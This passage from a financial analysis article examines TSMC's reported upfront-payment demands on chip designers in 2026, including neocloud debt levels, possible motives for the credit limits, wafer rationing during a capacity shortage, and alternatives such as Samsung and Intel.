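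Relative to revenue, Nvidia has guaranteed more than Cisco or Nortel lent, but its high profits mean it could cover the loss much more easily. Most of its guarantee is for buildings that don't exist yet. The comparison leaves out Nvidia's shares in AI companies, which would lose value in the same crisis, and Nvidia's profits would fall too.

### How indebted are neoclouds?

STAR Market Daily cites brokers' figures for two samples of companies.

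| | Four listed neoclouds | Six large technology companies |
|---|---|---|
| Net debt compared with yearly EBITDA, 2026 | 7.5 times | 0.1 times |
| Liabilities as a share of assets, 2025 | 84% | 45% |

EBITDA is a company's profit before interest, taxes and the falling value of its equipment. A neocloud with debt of 7.5 times its EBITDA spends more than half of its EBITDA on interest if it borrows at 7%, and all of it at about 13%. Kahn reported in 2025 that startups building data centers often had to pay as much as 15%. A neocloud also has to replace its chips eventually, a cost that EBITDA doesn't include.

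STAR Market Daily names neither the brokers nor the companies in their samples. The neocloud sample has only four companies, so a single one could move the average a great deal. CoreWeave alone had about $30 billion of debt in June. Whether the six large companies include Oracle would also matter, because its debt was much more expensive to insure than Nvidia's. The debt ratio covers all of 2026, so it must rely partly on forecasts.

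The first ratio may improve as a neocloud grows, because the company borrows for a data center before earning anything from it. If its EBITDA doubled next year and its debt stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 7.5 to 3.75. But its debt may also grow. CoreWeave planned to spend $31 billion to $35 billion on new equipment and facilities in 2026, more than its total debt in June.

If a company's liabilities equal 84% of its assets, a 16% fall in the value of those assets would wipe out its owners' capital. The large technology companies could survive a fall of 55%. But liabilities include unpaid supplier bills as well as loans. The server maker Quanta had an even higher ratio, 87%, though its business is very different.

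The gap between the two groups is so large that different samples probably wouldn't reverse it, but they could hide weak borrowers among the large companies. Cailianshe quotes an investor who said financing for Meta's $12 billion data center in Texas was priced like B- bonds, which are well below investment grade.

STAR Market Daily also cites the investment bank CICC, which expects credit to tighten mainly for weak borrowers and compares them to subprime borrowers. CICC warns that delays in building data centers could postpone revenue and leave borrowers unable to repay their loans on schedule.

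### Does the reported policy target debt-financed orders?

The argument linking borrowed money to TSMC's reported demand is that many final buyers of AI chips depend on debt, and if they failed, the losses would reach TSMC through its direct customers. A credit limit would reduce those losses.

Nvidia's sales partly support the premise about borrowing. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October. Neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion, or 44%. The neoclouds' share is smaller than 44%, because that second group includes many buyers that aren't heavy borrowers. But the group's purchases grew 195% in a year, accounting for more than half of the growth in Nvidia's data center revenue. A lending crisis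 could therefore damage TSMC's future growth more than its existing business.

A neocloud's failure is much less likely to leave TSMC with unpaid bills. Neoclouds mostly buy Nvidia chips, and Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October. In July, its largest direct customer owed it about $14 billion, or 22% of its receivables. If that customer had paid nothing, Nvidia would have lost about a fifth of one quarter's profit. If Nvidia accounts for 19% of what customers owe TSMC, the same as its share of TSMC's revenue, it owed TSMC about $2.6 billion in June, which is less than four days' profit.

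A collapse in demand would be harder for Nvidia to absorb, because its profits would fall just as its bills from suppliers came due. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some agreements before it places firm orders, but doing so would leave TSMC with fewer chips to make.

The biggest problem with the argument is that the credit limits reportedly affect custom chip designers most. Their most important AI clients are companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which can usually pay without help from Nvidia, so demanding cash from GUC or Alchip would be a strange way for TSMC to protect itself from neocloud debt. The argument works better if a designer's client is a young AI lab that spends more than it earns, or if the designer's own banks stop lending because they have lost money on AI.

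Credit limits also do not protect TSMC from a fall in orders, which could cost it far more than unpaid bills. Customers outside its ten largest owed it about $2.2 billion in June. If all of them failed and TSMC lost 60% of that money, it would take a one-time loss of $1.3 billion. If its revenue from high-performance computing fell by 20% from the third-quarter level, it would lose $6.4 billion of sales every quarter, and its quarterly profit before tax would fall by about $5 billion even after savings on materials and wages.

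### Other explanations

The limits may be routine credit control, since growing orders could push chip designers past them even if all the designers' customers were rich. Nvidia also varies its payment terms according to customers' finances. It gives its safest customers up to a year to pay, while the advance payments it held from customers rose from $160 million in January to $2.8 billion in July. It may have asked neoclouds for some of that money because it was worried about their debt, but suppliers were setting different credit terms for different customers long before AI.

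TSMC could also be using cash to ration scarce capacity. If two customers want the same wafers, it can favor the one that pays early. Or it may want to protect its investment in factories that will open in several years. The capacity prepayments, which are for future production, fit this explanation better than the credit limits do.

| Explanation | Who would have to pay cash | When TSMC would probably relax |
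|---|---|---|
| Worry about debt-financed demand | Designers whose clients rely on loans, even if the designers are financially sound | When neoclouds and AI labs can borrow more easily |
| Routine credit control | Any customer whose purchases outgrow its finances, including designers of phone chips | When the customer raises capital or finds a guarantor |
| Rationing of scarce capacity | Customers that want the scarcest wafers and packaging | When the shortage ends |
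| Protection of TSMC's investment | Customers that want capacity in new factories, including rich ones | When those factories are open and full |

The best test would compare two chip designers of similar size and financial strength, one with Google as its client and the other with a heavily indebted neocloud. If TSMC gave the first designer a much higher limit, it would be taking the client's debt into account. If both had the same limit, TSMC would probably be applying ordinary credit rules to its direct customers. If TSMC still demanded upfront cash despite a guarantee from Google, unpaid bills would not be its main concern.

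TSMC's next accounts could provide weaker evidence. If TSMC became more worried about unpaid bills after June, its loss allowance should rise as a share of what customers owe. A large rise in long-term prepayments with no change in the allowance would suggest it was worried instead about filling its future factories.

For now, routine credit control is the most likely reason for the limits, because it explains why they affect designers with rich clients. Worry about AI debt may explain why TSMC would enforce them more strictly this autumn, after the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt had more than doubled. That worry is also a good reason to ask for capacity prepayments.

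## Sharing out scarce capacity by ability to pay

TSMC's reported demand for upfront cash could change who gets its wafers, because customers want more than it can make. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on December 4, 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, used her speech to ask for more wafers. C.C. Wei told the customers present that TSMC had none left to give, according to *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能* (何, 2026).

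### Rationing without an auction

A seller that can't meet demand can raise its price until enough buyers drop out. TSMC raises prices, but not by that much. At its shareholders' meeting in June, Wei said that he envied memory makers' 80% gross margins but that TSMC would not suddenly quadruple its prices as they had, the Central News Agency (2026) reported in *魏哲家：台積電要永續經營 不會像記憶體廠突然漲價*. This restraint makes business sense because an advanced chip takes years to design, and few companies would start if wafer prices might quadruple before they finished.

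TSMC therefore has to choose between customers that are all willing to pay its price, and it doesn't publish its rules for choosing. A foundry can consider earlier commitments, prepayments, past purchases, and whether a design is ready for production. In Arizona, Wei called Apple, AMD and Nvidia good friends and asked what the others would do if one customer got all the capacity. TSMC also benefits from supplying several large customers, because it would have little bargaining power with only one.

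Rationing gives customers a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers and shares them in proportion to orders, and two customers need 60 each. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90 instead, it gets the 60 it needs and the other gets 40.

| Orders | Wafers each customer gets | Apparent shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 50 and 50 | 20 |
| 90 and 60 | 60 and 40 | 50 |
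| 90 and 90 | 50 and 50 | 80 |

A customer that orders 90 gets all the wafers it needs and leaves the other with fewer, so the other will probably do the same. Each then gets 50 again, but the foundry receives orders for 180 wafers instead of 120. If it builds enough capacity to make 180, a third of that capacity will stand idle.

Cash on delivery wouldn't stop customers from exaggerating their orders, because they don't pay for wafers they never receive. Payment with the order would make exaggeration more expensive, as would a capacity prepayment that the customer loses if it cancels. But if the foundry refunds the money, the customer loses only the interest, and a rich company might accept that loss to protect itself against a shortage.

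Customers would have even more reason to exaggerate if they could resell their capacity. If TSMC charged $20,000 for a wafer that another company would buy for $30,000, a customer could make $10,000 on each spare wafer. TSMC's ban on subletting and auctions should prevent this. Wei restated the ban in October in response to rumors that customers were reselling their wafer quotas, according to 三立新聞網's *台積電、馬斯克Terafab「談新廠合作」？*. The ban also means TSMC decides who gets any capacity a customer can't pay for.

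### What was short in 2026

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that in September TSMC was short of 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer capacity and of CoWoS packaging. The table uses figures and plans from 张's transcript of the October call.

| Process | Share of wafer revenue, third quarter of 2026 | What TSMC is doing |
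|---|---|---|
| 2-nanometer | 8% | More than doubling yearly capacity in 2027 |
| 3-nanometer | 33% | Adding factories and converting 5-nanometer equipment |
| 5-nanometer | 28% | Giving up some equipment to 3-nanometer production |
| 7-nanometer | 10% | Sharing capacity flexibly with the 5- and 3-nanometer processes |

TSMC doesn't normally expand a process once it has reached its planned capacity, but it is making an exception for the 3-nanometer process, which most new AI processors use. A new factory in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. Another in Tainan and one in Japan should follow in 2028. Because wafers take months to process, these factories won't provide much relief before the second half of 2027.

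Wei said in October that the shortage was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers kept asking for more as TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高*). Terry Tsao, who heads the Taiwan office of the industry association SEMI, expects demand to exceed supply even in 2028 and 2029.

Customers' money can't do much to speed this up. At the Arizona ceremony, Wei blamed a shortage of chipmaking machines and singled out the heads of ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make them, according to Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*. A prepayment made now can therefore help a customer get ahead of others in 2027, but it can hardly increase that year's wafer supply.

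Packaging is a separate bottleneck. It brought in slightly more than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, but an AI processor can't be used without it. Outside packaging companies were also full. Tien Wu, chief operating officer of ASE, said in June that demand had suddenly used up all the capacity ASE had planned over several years (DIGITIMES's *日月光吳田玉：AI一口氣塞爆產能 鬆口封測漲價有3層考量* (2026)). A designer that pays for extra wafers but can't get them packaged will have its money tied up in chips it can't sell.

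### How TSMC checks that demand is real

On the January 2026 earnings call, Wei said he was nervous about spending US$52 billion to US$56 billion on factories and equipment that year. According to TSMC's transcript, he had spent several months talking to TSMC's customers and the cloud companies that buy from them to make sure that demand was real. He had also checked the cloud companies' finances and concluded that they were very rich. They told him they had planned their power supply years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck.

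A cloud company that wants more wafers has an incentive to give such answers. In June, Wei said that TSMC trusted its customers but still checked with them and their customers, then joked that this was not certain to work, because nobody can fully predict AI demand (高 (2026), in *台積電又被抓出來講！魏哲家揭AI晶片荒真相 4大瓶頸「到處都是」*). By October, TSMC was sending staff to American data centers to check on construction and power.

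These visits can catch exaggerated demand that a credit check would miss. Suppose a cloud company is building a data center with 100 megawatts of power, enough to run 50,000 processors at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. If it orders 40,000 from each of two chip companies, planning to cancel whichever order arrives later, TSMC will see demand for 80,000. Both chip companies may be able to pay, but the data center won't have enough power for 30,000 of the processors.

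But the visits may put small buyers at a disadvantage. TSMC can easily visit a few large cloud companies, while a startup may have dozens of possible clients and no finished data center to show.

### Do cash terms favor large buyers?

The argument that TSMC's reported demand for upfront cash shares out capacity by ability to pay rests on three claims: capacity is short, financially weaker buyers can't raise the cash in time, and TSMC gives their share to stronger buyers.

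The shortage is well established, but the evidence that weaker buyers can't raise cash is mixed. MediaTek and Alchip seem to have raised enough money to pay on delivery, though perhaps not enough to pay before production. A designer that needed the money within weeks could also lose wafers even if investors would eventually provide it. Alchip sold shares overseas about a month after board approval, but a private share sale took it a year.

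TSMC could give those wafers to another small company that had the cash, but a large buyer is more likely to get them, because it probably has a finished design for the same process and orders that TSMC hasn't filled. People in the industry told STAR Market Daily that they expect large AI projects to get advanced wafers first and small ones to have much more trouble, but they didn't give an example of this happening.

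Large buyers also gain capacity for reasons unrelated to payment terms. Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced production and packaging in September, Chen reported, while Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3-nanometer capacity because it had sent more AI chip designs to production. If Amazon's share grows again next year, that won't be good evidence that cash terms caused the increase.

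The effect on TSMC's overall customer mix would probably be small. Customers outside the ten largest owed about 16% of its unpaid invoices in June. If they also buy about 16% of its output and lose a tenth of their wafers to the ten largest, whose share would then rise from 84% to 85.6%, the gain would make little difference to Nvidia or Apple. But a small designer that lost a tenth of its wafers could lose its growth for the year.

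### Three buyers

The effect on each buyer depends on its cash and on who will support it. The numbers in this table are invented and based on the assumptions that the buyers normally pay 30 days after TSMC completes the wafers and that the new terms apply only to purchases above the credit limit.

| Buyer | Wafers bought per month | Credit limit | Extra cash if it pays on completion | Extra cash if it pays 120 days before completion |
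|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich chip company | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | None | None |
| Small designer with a rich cloud client | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | $150 million |
| Startup with no guarantor | $10 million | None | $10 million | $50 million |

The cash-rich company never reaches its credit limit. It might still have to prepay for capacity, but it can afford to, and it could gain wafers if other buyers drop out.

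The small designer needs $30 million to $150 million, but its client can solve the problem by guaranteeing the bill. The client has good reason to do this when it can't easily get wafers elsewhere. If the client refuses and the designer can't borrow the money, the client may still get its chip by buying the wafers itself. Cloud companies were already asking TSMC directly for capacity in January.

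The client could also choose a richer designer for its next chip. According to 何, Broadcom has become one of TSMC's three largest customers within three years, mainly by designing AI chips for companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Demanding upfront cash might therefore shift custom chip work from small designers to Broadcom without reducing the number of custom chips.

The startup is in the worst position. On the stricter terms, it needs $50 million before it has sold a single chip, in addition to what it spent on the design. Investors who like the chip may provide the money, but the startup can't satisfy those who want to see sales first, because it has no chips to sell. It could order fewer wafers, use an older process or ask its first clients to pay early. It could also buy through one of TSMC's partners that handle manufacturing for other companies, but the partner would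 take on the same credit risk and probably want cash too.

The argument works well for the startup, but it works for the small designer only if the client won't help. The startup may also lose its place because TSMC might prefer a proven customer even if both could pay.

### Is cash a good way to ration wafers?

Demanding cash upfront protects TSMC from unpaid bills, and it makes customers less likely to order chips they can't sell, because they are risking their own money. During a shortage, that leaves more wafers for other customers. If customers stop exaggerating how many chips they need, TSMC can also plan its factories better.

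But a buyer's ability to pay is a poor measure of how useful its chips will be. If the startup's processor did twice as much work per watt as a rich competitor's, giving the startup's wafers to the competitor would leave data centers with less computing power from the same electricity. Buyers of AI chips would also have fewer suppliers, and the remaining ones could charge more. The damage could outlast the shortage if the startup ran out of money before TSMC's new factories opened.

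Paying upfront doesn't prove that anyone will use the chips either. A chip company can pay TSMC in full for processors that end up in a warehouse because its client's data center has no power. TSMC's site visits are a better test of whether the chips will be used.

TSMC has a fairly strong case for requiring prepayments from large customers, because their exaggerated orders could lead it to build factories it doesn't need. Its case for demanding cash from small designers is weaker, since they can't distort its plans much and their unpaid bills would cost it little compared with its profits. Accepting guarantees from the designers' clients would remove most of the remaining risk.

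TSMC could also set aside some capacity for new companies. Capacity worth 1% of its third-quarter revenue, or US$467 million, would be enough to supply about 15 startups like the one in the table. The company may already do something similar privately, since one of today's startups could be among its largest customers in ten years.

### Samsung and Intel

In June, BYD, Google, AMD and Tesla were reportedly turning to Samsung because TSMC's advanced production lines were full (Hsiao, 2026, in *Chip supply chains shift*). Chen described reports from the same month that Intel might make some of Google's TPUs and Samsung might make some of AMD's products.

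These are all large companies that can afford to design a chip for a second foundry. A small designer would find this much harder. Each foundry has its own design rules, so the designer would have to pay to redo much of its work and to make new masks before it sold anything.

Wei said in January that a customer needs two to three years to design a product for a new advanced process and another one to two years to reach high output. If that is right, a designer that left TSMC in November 2026 would start getting large numbers of chips from its new foundry sometime between late 2029 and late 2031. By then the shortage at TSMC might be over. Wei has an interest in making a switch sound difficult, and a simpler chip or one that already has a Samsung version could take less time. But even half that time would be too long for a startup that needs sales next year.

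Samsung and Intel might offer easier payment terms because they have more to gain from new customers than TSMC, which had 75% of the world foundry market in the third quarter, according to 何. A foundry with idle machines also loses less if a customer fails to pay. But neither company would want to make chips for a customer that couldn't pay at all.

Packaging is easier to move to another supplier than wafer production. A designer can have TSMC make the wafers and another company package them. TSMC explained on its July call that it can sell more wafers when rivals provide packaging that it lacks, so it has reason to welcome this (Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). But outside packaging doesn't help a designer with too little cash, because TSMC still has to be willing to make the wafers.

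Samsung and Intel are therefore realistic alternatives for Google or AMD, and might suit a designer starting a new chip. They are little help to a company that has already finished designing a chip for TSMC to make and needs it in 2027.

### Orders since the November report

On November 23, a week after the *Commercial Times* report, TSMC's Cliff Hou said that customers had not changed their orders or shipments and that long-term demand remained strong. Hou, who also chairs Taiwan's semiconductor industry association, spoke after a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to support confidence in the economy, according to DIGITIMES.

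Hou was responding to questions about "short-term events", not credit limits. The Central News Agency (2026) reported in *台積電侯永清：AI成長趨勢不變 未見客戶調整訂單或出貨* that Taiwan's economy minister named the turmoil at Nvidia and the US midterm elections as examples. The minister also said people at the meeting had warned against letting the market turmoil make it harder for small companies to raise money. Small designers could therefore have been short of cash even though TSMC's orders were strong.

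Total orders can stay the same even when some customers don't get what they want. Suppose TSMC can make 100 wafers and customers want 130. If a small designer gives up 5 of its wafers because it can't pay, TSMC can sell them to someone on the waiting list. It still sells 100 wafers, and its revenue doesn't change.

Chinese designers are an example of customers losing orders while TSMC stays busy. The Straits Times reported that TSMC was halting some of their orders under new US export rules, which took effect on November 19. Four days later, Hou said customers had made no changes. Both statements can be true because TSMC itself stopped those orders. It could likewise turn away a designer that lacked cash without the designer changing its order.

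The November coverage doesn't name any designer that delayed or canceled a chip because of TSMC's payment terms. Wei said in December that TSMC had no wafers left, but that doesn't show whether some small customers had lost their places, since its factories would be full either way.

It is also too early for lost orders to show up in sales. If a designer couldn't pay for AI processor wafers in late November, those wafers would probably have been finished in March 2027 and the packaged chips some weeks later, so the lost order wouldn't reduce the designer's revenue until the spring.
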